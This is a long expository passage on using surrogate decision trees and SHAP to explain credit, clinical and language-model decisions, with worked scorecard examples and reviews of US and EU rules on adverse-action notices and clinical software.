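On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on explaining credit denials. In Circular 2022-03, it had taken the position that a lender can't use its model's complexity to excuse missing or vague reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons don't accurately and specifically identify why they denied the credit. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of the law but left the statute and the regulation in place, and the commentary makes no exception for opaque models.

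In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminates the "effects test", or disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that hurt a protected group more than others. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special-purpose credit programs. These changes do not alter the duty to give reasons.

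Lenders still have a reason to measure a surrogate's fidelity separately for each group of applicants. If the tree misses more of the model's denials in one group, applicants in that group will receive wrong notices more often, and each wrong notice breaks the same rule on accuracy.

State law can add duties. Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions, applies from 1 January 2027, so a lender there will also have to check its notices against it.

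### How a scorecard yields reasons

A scorecard gives points for each factor and approves an applicant whose total reaches a pass mark. The commentary accepts a simple way of finding the reasons for a denial. For each factor $j$, the lender computes the shortfall

$$D_j=\bar s_j-s_j(x_j),$$

where $s_j(x_j)$ is the number of points the applicant received and $\bar s_j$ is the average in a comparison group. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The comparison group can be all applicants, or only those whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

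Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 200 and an applicant, G, gets 185. The numbers are invented.

| Factor | G's points | Average, all applicants | Average, barely approved | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against barely approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of income | 16 | 40 | 38 | 24 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 29 | 45 | 36 | 16 | 7 |
| Recent credit applications | 33 | 38 | 42 | 5 | 9 |
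| Income | 45 | 42 | 36 | −3 | −9 |
| Payment history | 62 | 60 | 50 | −2 | −12 |
| Total | 185 | 225 | 202 | 40 | 17 |

Debt comes first in both comparisons. If the lender gives two reasons, the second is length of credit history when it compares G with all applicants, and recent applications when it compares G with people who barely passed. Either notice would be acceptable, so a denial doesn't have a single correct list of reasons. But a list that included income or payment history would be wrong, because G beat the average on each of them in both comparisons.

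The comparison with barely approved applicants is probably more useful to G, because the shortfalls it shows add up to the 17 points that separate G from a typical approved applicant.

A lender with a scorecard can take its reasons for a denial directly from the model, so it needs no surrogate. The usual argument for a more complex model is that it predicts better. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) says such models may also open up credit to people whom traditional methods assess poorly. About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and an estimated 12.5% had too little data in 2020 for the most common scores. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, developed the framework with banks, and it reflects the experience of large banks that build these models. Some of the benefit it describes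 comes from new data, such as records of bank account transactions. A scorecard could use these data too, so a fair comparison would give both models the same inputs. On the credit data from the FICO challenge, readable models predicted nearly as well as opaque ones.

### An applicant on the wrong leaf

A scorecard is useful for testing a surrogate because the reasons for its decisions are known. Suppose an analyst fits a three-leaf tree to the scorecard's decisions. The tree denies anyone with an income below 40,000 dollars, denies anyone else who missed two or more payments in the past year, and approves the rest.

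G earns 58,000 dollars and missed no payments, so G lands in the "approve" leaf. The scorecard approves 95% of the applicants who reach this leaf, but it denied G. The lender has to send a notice, and the tree provides no reason for the denial because both tests on G's path favoured approval.

A program that fills in notices automatically might take the reasons from the tree's "deny" leaves. The notice would then wrongly list income and payment history and omit debt, the principal reason for the denial.

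G could lose a lot of time by following this notice. If the scorecard awards at most 50 points for income and 65 for payment history, earning the maximum on both would raise G's total to only 193, and G would still be denied. Reducing G's debt until it earned 38 points, the average among barely approved applicants, would bring the total to 207.

If a fourth leaf denied applicants with debt above 40% of income, G, whose debt is 43%, would land in it and the notice would correctly list debt. But other applicants the model denied would remain in the "approve" leaf, and there can be many of them even when average fidelity is high. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, a tree with 95% fidelity gave no reasons for 300 of the model's 800 denials.

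The lender can at least identify these people by comparing the model's output with the tree's. It could use the tree to explain denials on which the two agree and find another method for the rest. The opposite error, where the tree predicts a denial for someone the model approves, doesn't affect denial notices because the applicant gets the loan.

### Right decision, wrong reasons

But a surrogate tree can agree with a model's decisions and still give the wrong reasons for them. For 999 applicants in 1,000, a tree that splits on rent can reach the same decision as a model that uses income. Every denied applicant would then get a notice about rent, a factor the model never scored. The reverse mistake, a tree that splits on income when the model relies on rent, could hide that reliance from the lender's own compliance staff. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment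 records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

Even a tree with perfect fidelity that uses the right features can leave out a reason. For example, a model might refuse anyone with an income below 40,000 dollars or debt above 40% of income. A three-leaf tree that tests income first reproduces this model exactly. Applicant H earns 30,000 dollars and has debt equal to 50% of income. H's path ends after the income test, so a notice based on the path lists only income. If H's income rose to 45,000 dollars and H's debt was still above 40% of income, the lender would refuse the loan again. Debt therefore qualifies as a principal reason as much as income does, and under the commentary the lender can't omit principal reasons.

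Borrower E from the loan table has the opposite problem, since E's path includes an income test that played no part in the refusal. Reducing a path to a sufficient reason removes such tests, but it doesn't help H. Income and debt are each sufficient reasons for H's refusal, so a program that searches for one minimal reason stops when it finds either one.

The lender could instead list every minimal sufficient reason, but there may be far too many. Suppose a model refuses anyone with at least five of ten warning signs. For an applicant with all ten, any five form a minimal sufficient reason, which makes 252 in total. To write a notice with about four reasons, the lender needs some way to rank the factors.

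### Reasons from feature contributions

SHAP, which gives each feature a score for one prediction, provides such a ranking. It starts from the model's average output in a comparison group, fills in the applicant's values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. That change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages the change over all possible orders.

For H, we can use the six borrowers in the loan table as the comparison group. The either-or model refuses three of them, so the refusal rate starts at 50%. If we fill in H's income first, the rate rises to 100% and the debt adds nothing. If we fill in the debt first, the rate also rises to 100% and the income adds nothing. Each feature adds 50 points in one order and none in the other, for an average of 25, so a notice based on these scores would list both.

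For E, however, filling in the income of 63,000 dollars first lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 17%, because only one of the six debts in the table is above the limit. E's debt then raises the rate by 83 points, to 100%. If the debt is filled in first, it adds 50 points and the income then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, debt contributes +67 points and income −17, so the notice would correctly list only debt.

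On a scorecard, SHAP gives the same reasons as the commentary's method. Filling in G's debt replaces the average of 40 points with G's 16, no matter which other factors the program has already filled in. The change is −24 in every order, so the average change is also −24. In general, factor $j$ contributes exactly $-D_j$. This holds only if the lender uses the same comparison group for both methods, applies SHAP to the score rather than the yes-or-no decision, and fills in missing values without adjusting them to the values already known.

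The equality holds for any additive model, meaning one that adds up a separate score for each feature, even if the model is hard to read. For example, a boosted ensemble of 500 trees with one split each is additive because every tree tests a single feature, so the lender can compute reasons from it as easily as from a scorecard.

When features interact, as they do in the either-or model, factors don't have fixed point values, so the commentary's method has nothing to subtract. SHAP can still assign each factor a contribution, but the commentary mentions neither SHAP nor surrogate trees. A lender that uses either has to argue that its results are similar enough to those of an accepted method.

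SHAP's rankings also depend on how the lender divides its data into features. Suppose the lender replaces the debt factor with three overlapping measures of debt, and G falls 8 points short of the average on each. Length of credit history, with a shortfall of 16, now ranks first, even though the three debt measures still add up to a shortfall of 24. A lender with many related features should therefore combine their contributions before picking the top four.

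### Testing the reasons

Lenders can buy explanation software or use free tools. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to evaluate tools from seven companies and several open-source ones for use in consumer lending. A tool's reliability can depend on the model, so a good general reputation isn't enough. FinRegLab (2026) lists steps for adapting notices to machine learning, including validating a technique in the context where the lender applies it.

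To check a factor listed on a denial notice, the lender can replace a denied applicant's value for it with one typical of barely approved applicants, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the model now approves. The lender repeats this for many denied applicants and compares the approval rate with the rate from changing randomly chosen factors.

Here is the check for G, with one factor changed at a time.

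| Factor changed | G's new total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of income | 207 | approve |
| Recent credit applications | 194 | deny |
| Length of credit history | 192 | deny |
| Income | 176 | deny |
| Payment history | 173 | deny |

Only one of the five factors, debt, passes, so a factor picked at random would pass one time in five. A program might have taken two reasons from the "deny" leaves of the three-leaf tree, and both lower G's total.

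The check would wrongly reject both of H's reasons, because correcting either one alone still leaves H refused. So the lender also has to change factors in pairs or larger sets. Another weakness is that changing one value at a time may produce an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 25-year-old with a 20-year credit history.

The main argument against using a surrogate tree for notices is that the lender has access to the model and can query it directly about each denied applicant. Changing every possible combination of five factors takes only 31 queries per applicant. An outside researcher, by contrast, may have only a fixed set of recorded decisions and no better option than to fit a tree to them.

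### Several stages, and higher rates

A loan decision often involves more than one model. FinRegLab describes a lender that approves scores of 700 or higher, rejects scores below 600 and examines the applications in between more closely. Under the commentary, the reasons for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. For an applicant with a score of 580, the reasons must be factors in the score. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then rejects the application, the reasons must be ones that the employee considered, even if the score included the same facts. If the score falls between the two cutoffs and an employee then denies the application, the reasons must come from both stages. Some lenders also automatically deny applications for certain factors, such as a past bankruptcy, and must disclose the specific factor that led to the denial.

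A tree fitted to the lender's final decisions would mix these stages. Suppose an applicant with a score of 650 has a lot of debt, and an employee turns the application down mainly because of gaps in the work record. The tree may place this person in a leaf for high debt because the scoring model rejected most of the other people there. The lender can avoid this by fitting the tree only to the scoring model's output, but it must then ask the employee for their reasons.

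FinRegLab notes that lenders have to give the principal reasons for charging approved borrowers higher rates, as well as for denials. In its example, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6% and one with a score of 660 pays 6.7%. A tree fitted to approvals and denials classifies both as "approve", so it can't explain the difference in rates, and the lender needs reasons based on the score itself.

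### Using the tree to check the model

Bank supervisors are concerned more broadly with whether a bank understands and controls the models it relies on. A surrogate tree is more useful for showing this than for writing denial notices, because a validator can check the tree's splits against the model.

On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, updated its guidance on model risk together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (OCC, 2026). The Federal Reserve's version, SR 26-2, includes interpretability measures and benchmarking (comparing a model with an alternative) among the options for validating a model. The guidance sets no enforceable standard and doesn't cover generative AI.

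A surrogate tree helps people interpret a complex model, while a tree fitted to actual repayments and defaults can serve as a benchmark for how much accuracy that model adds.

Suppose a surrogate tree suggests that the model denies applicants with debts between 20% and 25% of income but approves similar applicants with slightly more debt. That would be odd, so the validator queries the model with different amounts of debt to find out whether the defect is in the model or only in the tree.

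The OCC issued more guidance on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that uses the US administration's new name for AI. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that the framework covers credit decisions and treats explainability as a possible factor in judging how risky a use is. The framework acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but it doesn't change banks' legal obligations or create enforceable requirements.

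Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considers the OCC's AI guidance inadequate. It objects that the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, as well as independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably change more, because Regulation B already gives rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. An auditor with access to the model can check whether those reasons are true, which an applicant can't do.

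Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised similar concerns in a speech on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), Barr said developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He also called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending.

Surrogate trees are particularly hard to replicate, because a tree fitted to a new sample can have different splits even if the model hasn't changed. A lender that refitted its tree every quarter might deny the same application twice and give different reasons each time. Keeping one fixed tree for each version of the model would prevent that, but the reasons could still be wrong.

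### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law requires more than a list of factors. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract worth ten euros a month to a customer known as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and CK wanted to know how the company had reached it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

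The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that shows the person which of their data went into the assessment and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step satisfies this duty. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see it and weigh both sides' interests.

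The words "actually applied" are a problem for a surrogate tree because the lender applied the model, not the tree. A lender could describe the tree as an approximation and report its fidelity, but applicants like G would still have no explanation for their own refusal.

The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender that takes this information from a tree's thresholds has to check them against the model. G's four-leaf tree sets the limit for debt at 40% of income, which implies that G would get the loan at 39%. If debt at 39% earns 21 points on the scorecard, G's total would be 190 and the lender would still deny the loan. The inaccurate threshold would make an EU explanation of what would have changed the result false, but it wouldn't affect a US notice, which needs only the word "debt".

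SmarterArticles also describes research from 2026 in which a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" and three researchers in Germany show that the most popular methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong. A surrogate tree has the same limitation, since a faithful one reproduces the model's mistakes. An explanation can still help someone spot incorrect data or a factor that shouldn't count, but finding out whether the model rejects people who would have repaid requires data on repayments.

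The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. It applies even if an employee makes the final decision based on the system's output. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, but the GDPR and the Court's ruling already bind lenders that automate their credit decisions.

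## Explaining clinical predictions

Unlike a rejected borrower in the United States, a patient whom software rates as low risk usually can't demand reasons. The main rules on clinical software protect patients indirectly, through a clinician who is supposed to judge a recommendation before acting on it. The reader of a clinical surrogate tree is therefore likely to be a clinician who can overrule the model but may have only a minute to decide.

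### When software escapes device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Under the statute, which GovInfo publishes, exempt software can't process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment. It must also have three purposes:

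- to display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
- to support or give recommendations to a health care professional
- to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can cancel the exemption for a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In deciding, the Secretary must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's output.

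Software that fails the test can still be sold legally, but as a device, and the FDA can then demand evidence that it is safe and effective. A developer can therefore either show clinicians enough to check each recommendation themselves or let a regulator examine whether the product works. Software that advises patients directly has only the second option, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

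### What the clinician has to see

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version allows software to offer a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Such software still technically fails the test, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it if it meets every other condition.

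Urgent uses stay outside the exemption. The FDA won't enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and so is an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review anything and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A surrogate tree therefore can't bring a sepsis alarm into the exemption, however small and faithful the tree is.

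For less urgent software, the FDA recommends that developers provide

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, with instructions for obtaining them and an account of why they matter
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

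These recommendations aren't binding, and a developer may meet the statutory condition in another way. An opaque classifier can also qualify. The FDA lists AI techniques among the approaches a developer might describe, and expects adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software".

One example in the FDA guidance shows where a surrogate could help, although the guidance doesn't call for a surrogate or a fidelity figure. A program reads a woman's medical record and her latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has time to study the evidence. The FDA nevertheless classifies the program as a device, for three reasons. The developer doesn't adequately disclose which parts of the record the program considers. It also gives no details on whether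 the development and validation data were independent. Finally, the clinician can't see the key variables behind the recommendations.

A path through a surrogate tree is one way to show the key variables behind a recommendation, provided the model uses the same variables. Suppose the developer adds a tree with 92% fidelity and clinics use the program for 5,000 women a year. The tree would give a different recommendation from the model for 400 of them. The program can detect these cases and display a notice that no explanation is available, which fits the FDA's advice to show what is unknown. The tree could also reach the same recommendation as the model by different criteria, and the clinician would then review criteria that the model did not use.

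The FDA also recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first, to avoid overloading the reader. This is a reason to show a single path, cut down to the tests that matter, instead of the whole tree.

In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint transparency principles for software that is a medical device. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's logic, but only when it is available. A developer can therefore follow the principles without explaining an opaque model's individual outputs.

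### A disclosure rule on its way out

A separate US rule, HTI-1, applies to clinical models through hospitals' electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal programme that certifies this software. HTI-1 covers any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition doesn't depend on the tool's risk or intended use. It includes sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores.

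Since January 2025, certified software that offers such a tool has had to give its users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The attributes describe the tool as a whole and do not include fidelity, so a developer could supply them all without explaining any individual prediction.

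Most of that duty is about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all requirements for AI "model cards", ONC's term for these disclosures. The final rule removes only 14 criteria but does eliminate the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule also drops a duty to manage the tools' risks. The old duties formally stand until it takes effect. The Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January 2027.

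According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters replied that the main readers were always the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor such tools, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good reply, and it applies to surrogate trees, which have the same two audiences. The people who approve a tool for a whole hospital have far more time to read a tree than clinicians do at the bedside.

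Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates its case when it concludes that many tools inside health records now face only the discrimination rule because they fall outside the FDA's device review. A tool that avoids device law through the decision-support exemption must still let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, and the information the FDA lists for this purpose overlaps heavily with the old source attributes. But the list is only advice, and a developer can decide that its own software is exempt without asking the FDA first. A hospital that wants to be sure of getting the information therefore has to require it in the purchase contract. It has to do the same for a surrogate tree, which it should want tested on its own patients.

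### Devices in the European Union

European law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into a class that requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The manufacturer has to provide clinical evidence and tell users about the device's performance and remaining risks, but it doesn't have to explain individual outputs.

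The AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need this kind of independent assessment, though an amendment postponed these duties until 2 August 2028. Developers will have to make such a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and describe any features that help explain its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard its output.

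A surrogate tree could be one of those explanatory features, but the Act doesn't require one or set a minimum fidelity. A manufacturer that supplied a tree without reporting its fidelity would still be taking a risk, because a clinician can't use a tree to interpret an output appropriately if the tree is wrong about that output. The Act's right to an explanation covers credit decisions and emergency triage systems, but not medical devices in general.

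### The patients with nail infections

The best-known clinical finding from a surrogate tree comes from Bastani and colleagues, who trained a random forest to predict diabetes from the diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details of one health care provider's patients. They then extracted a tree with 31 nodes. Part of the branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol tested first for a fungal nail infection, then for several other diagnoses. Oddly, the tree labelled patients with any of these conditions "low risk" and those with none "high risk".

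A physician who examined the tree told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes, but suggested an explanation. Someone with a diagnosed nail infection has seen a doctor, who may also have noticed the risk of diabetes and recommended ways to reduce it. Someone with no diagnoses may not have seen a doctor in the past year. The researchers then checked records of patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Those with no previous visits had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with one, even though one would expect people who see a doctor to be sicker. This supports the physician's explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who go to the doctor may differ in other ways.

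The association between nail infection and lower risk is dangerous if a hospital uses the forest to decide who needs preventive care. Patients with a nail infection are at lower risk partly because someone intervened, and the forest's "low risk" label would give the hospital a reason to stop intervening.

A ranking of features would not have shown this. Bastani and colleagues computed each feature's relative influence, its overall contribution to the forest's predictions, and none of the diagnoses in this part of the tree made the top 40. Their effect exists only within a subgroup. The correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was 0.008 across all patients, but −0.098 among patients over 50 with high cholesterol. The tree showed this reversal because the path to these diagnoses had already separated out that subgroup.

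The researchers confirmed that the effect was statistically significant in both the data and the forest, and they found a similar branch, starting with chest pain, in a tree for a second provider's patients. Both findings make it less likely that the odd branch was an accident of sampling.

The forest was a poor predictor, however. Its F1 score against the true outcomes was 0.24. Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, and if the same was true of the test set, labelling every patient "high risk" would score

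$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.118}{1+0.118}=0.21.$$

The test set had 174 patients, about 20 of whom would have had diabetes. A forest that found 12 of them and raised 68 false alarms would have an F1 score of 0.24. With so few cases, that score can't be distinguished from the score of a rule that labels every patient high risk. The tree was useful for explaining the forest, but no hospital should have used the forest, and a simple accuracy test would have been enough to reject it.

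Comparing trees for two providers revealed another problem, which was that their doctors used some diagnosis codes at different rates. At the first provider, 30% of patients had the code for an unspecified type of high cholesterol and 2% had the code for a mixed type. At the second, the figures were 18% and 19%. Doctors there also recorded impaired fasting glucose, an early sign of diabetes, in 10% of patients, compared with 1% at the first provider. That diagnosis appeared in an explanation of the second provider's forest but never in those of the first. A hospital that bought a model trained elsewhere could use a tree to see which codes the model depends on, then count how often its own doctors use them.

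### Other clinical surrogates

Some surrogates for clinical models have been too complex for a clinician to read. In *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on the records of children in intensive care, then fitted boosted trees to the networks' predicted probabilities. The boosted trees predicted outcomes about as well as the networks, but an ensemble of trees is itself an opaque classifier, so readers got only a ranking of features and a few sample trees.

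The single trees for heart disease, depression, sepsis and HIV are easier to read, and their predictions matched those of the models they explain in roughly 80% to 95% of cases.

### What explanations do for clinicians

Both the US exemption and the AI Act's oversight rules rest on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

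The clinicians then saw a model's predictions for further cases. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians were also shown, as an explanation, a heat map of the areas on the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
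|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard ones helped it. Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points clinicians lost with the biased predictions, and that difference could be due to chance.

A heat map is a weak test of what a tree could do, because it shows which parts of an image influenced the model but can't express a rule about age. A tree for the biased model might contain the split "aged 80 or over" with the answer "pneumonia" right below it, and many clinicians would object to that. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students rejected a bail model when they could see that it used race, so a stated rule can make readers wary. But the problem isn't always so obvious. Finding it in the diabetes tree took a physician who examined the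 tree with the researchers, and a clinician who sees only one patient's path might accept "no nail infection" as a harmless detail. Jabbour and colleagues' result is a good reason to test any surrogate on clinicians before counting it as a safeguard.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals shouldn't rely on explanations of individual predictions. An explanation is an approximation that may be wrong for a given patient. Even when it is right, someone has to decide whether the model's use of a feature makes sense, and people tend to read a sensible reason into whatever they see. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI to be validated thoroughly on varied groups of patients instead, just as medicine accepts drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands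 because trials have shown that they work. They accept explanations as a tool for developers and auditors looking for faults.

The diabetes study illustrates their point about reading in reasons. Bastani and colleagues found that among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the forest predicted a higher risk for the younger ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. They offer two explanations: high cholesterol may be a more serious sign in a young person, or doctors may push older patients harder to take preventive measures. The tree is equally compatible with both. The first would be a reason to trust the prediction, while the second would be another case in which the forest predicted a lower risk because of better care rather than better health.

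But the nail infections show why validation alone is not enough. Suppose 20% of patients over 50 with high cholesterol develop diabetes without a doctor's advice, and 12% with it. Suppose also that all those with a recorded nail infection have had advice, and the rest have had none. A model that predicts 12% for the first group and 20% for the second is exactly right. It will pass validation on new records from the same hospital, and from any other hospital where doctors behave the same way. If the hospital then stops advising the "low risk" group, that group's rate will rise to 20%, or 80 more cases of diabetes per 1,000 patients.

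What validation can detect therefore depends on its type. A test on past records measures whether predictions were right under the care patients received at the time. A randomised trial, in which some clinics use the model and others don't, measures what happens when people act on its predictions, so it could reveal the extra cases. Such trials are slow and expensive, and diabetes takes years to develop. A physician can read a 31-node tree in an afternoon, and if they find something suspicious, the developer can fix the model before any trial begins. Ghassemi and colleagues' concession to developers and auditors covers this use, so the two sides disagree less about the diabetes tree than about showing its paths to clinicians at the bedside.

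Rudin proposes using a readable model instead of the opaque one, which would suit both sides if it predicted well enough. Clinicians could review the actual basis of each recommendation, and researchers could still run a trial. A readable model would not have solved the nail infection problem, because a tree fitted directly to the same patients' outcomes could have learned the same pattern.

Hospitals can also learn from how often people overrule a tool, without explaining the model. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is piloting AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This strongly suggests a problem with the tool or how the pilot uses it, but the figures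 can't show which features led to the refusals or whether the reviewers were right.

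## Explaining large language models compared with fitting a tree

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program uses these probabilities to pick the next token. A tree-fitting program can't handle such a model directly because text has no columns. A tree can split loan applications on income because every application has that field, but a split on whether the seventh token is "not" becomes meaningless as soon as the writer adds a word at the start. There are also far too many possible inputs to sample well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts.

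Outputs are harder to compare too. Two answers can mean the same thing and share hardly any words, so researchers often compare predictions of the next token. A surrogate that picks the same token as the model 99% of the time would reproduce only 13% of 200-token answers in full, if its errors were independent. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, because it usually samples tokens at random. If it answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question in 90% of repeats, a surrogate that always predicts "yes" matches a single recorded answer only 90% of the time.

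A loan model performs one task, whereas a language model translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Rao's complexity gap implies that an explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input, and for a language model the disagreement could extend to whole tasks. Researchers therefore usually explain one task, one prompt or one part of the network at a time.

### Trees over text features

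A language model is easiest to explain with a tree when it is used as a classifier. In an invented example, a lender uses one to flag complaints among its incoming emails. An analyst chooses two features, whether an email mentions a mistake by the lender and whether it asks for action, and notes both for 1,000 emails. The analyst then records the model's label for each email and fits a tree to the labels as usual.

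| Mentions a mistake | Asks for action | Emails | Emails the model flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 200 | 180 |
| yes | no | 150 | 90 |
| no | yes | 250 | 50 |
| no | no | 400 | 10 |

A one-leaf tree has a fidelity of 67%. A two-leaf tree that flags every email mentioning a mistake has a fidelity of 86%, and no larger tree does better, because each row of the table already gets its most common label. To raise fidelity further, the analyst needs a new feature, and reading the 60 unflagged emails in the second row might suggest one.

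Someone also has to assign each text a value for every feature. A word search takes little compute and is easy to check, but a search for "mistake" would wrongly count "you have never made a mistake" as reporting one. A second language model would classify that sentence correctly, but the explanation would then depend on another opaque model.

*ACT* (2025) describes trees that split on single words as hard to interpret, because they ignore context and struggle with negation, irony and rephrasing. Its own trees split on plain-language questions, which a language model answers at each node. The paper trains these trees to predict true labels, but an analyst could fit the same kind of tree to a model's predicted labels.

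*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) compares word-based and concept-based explanations of two language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. The word-based surrogate is a decision tree over influential words, built with an earlier method, GELPE. The concept-based surrogate is a set of rules over concepts, built with the paper's own method, GloVE.

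A separate language model finds the concepts by listing reasons for and against each judgement. LIME picks out the words that influenced the judge most, and a check removes any reason those words don't support. In one example, a judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. In the explanation, the cutting was the reason for the label and the cooking was a reason against it. GloVE then merges similar concepts from many such explanations into general rules.

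For the judge Granite Guardian, the concept rules averaged 85% fidelity over seven data sets, and the word trees averaged 52%. On two data sets, the word tree's fidelity was 34% and 22%, so reversing all its answers would have raised its fidelity. For the other judge, LlamaGuard, the rules averaged 78% and the trees 80%, but their F1 scores differed greatly on some data sets.

| Data set (judge: LlamaGuard) | Word tree, agreement | Word tree, F1 | Concept rules, agreement | Concept rules, F1 |
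|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 99% | 0.99 | 97% | 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 73% | 0.16 | 73% | 0.70 |
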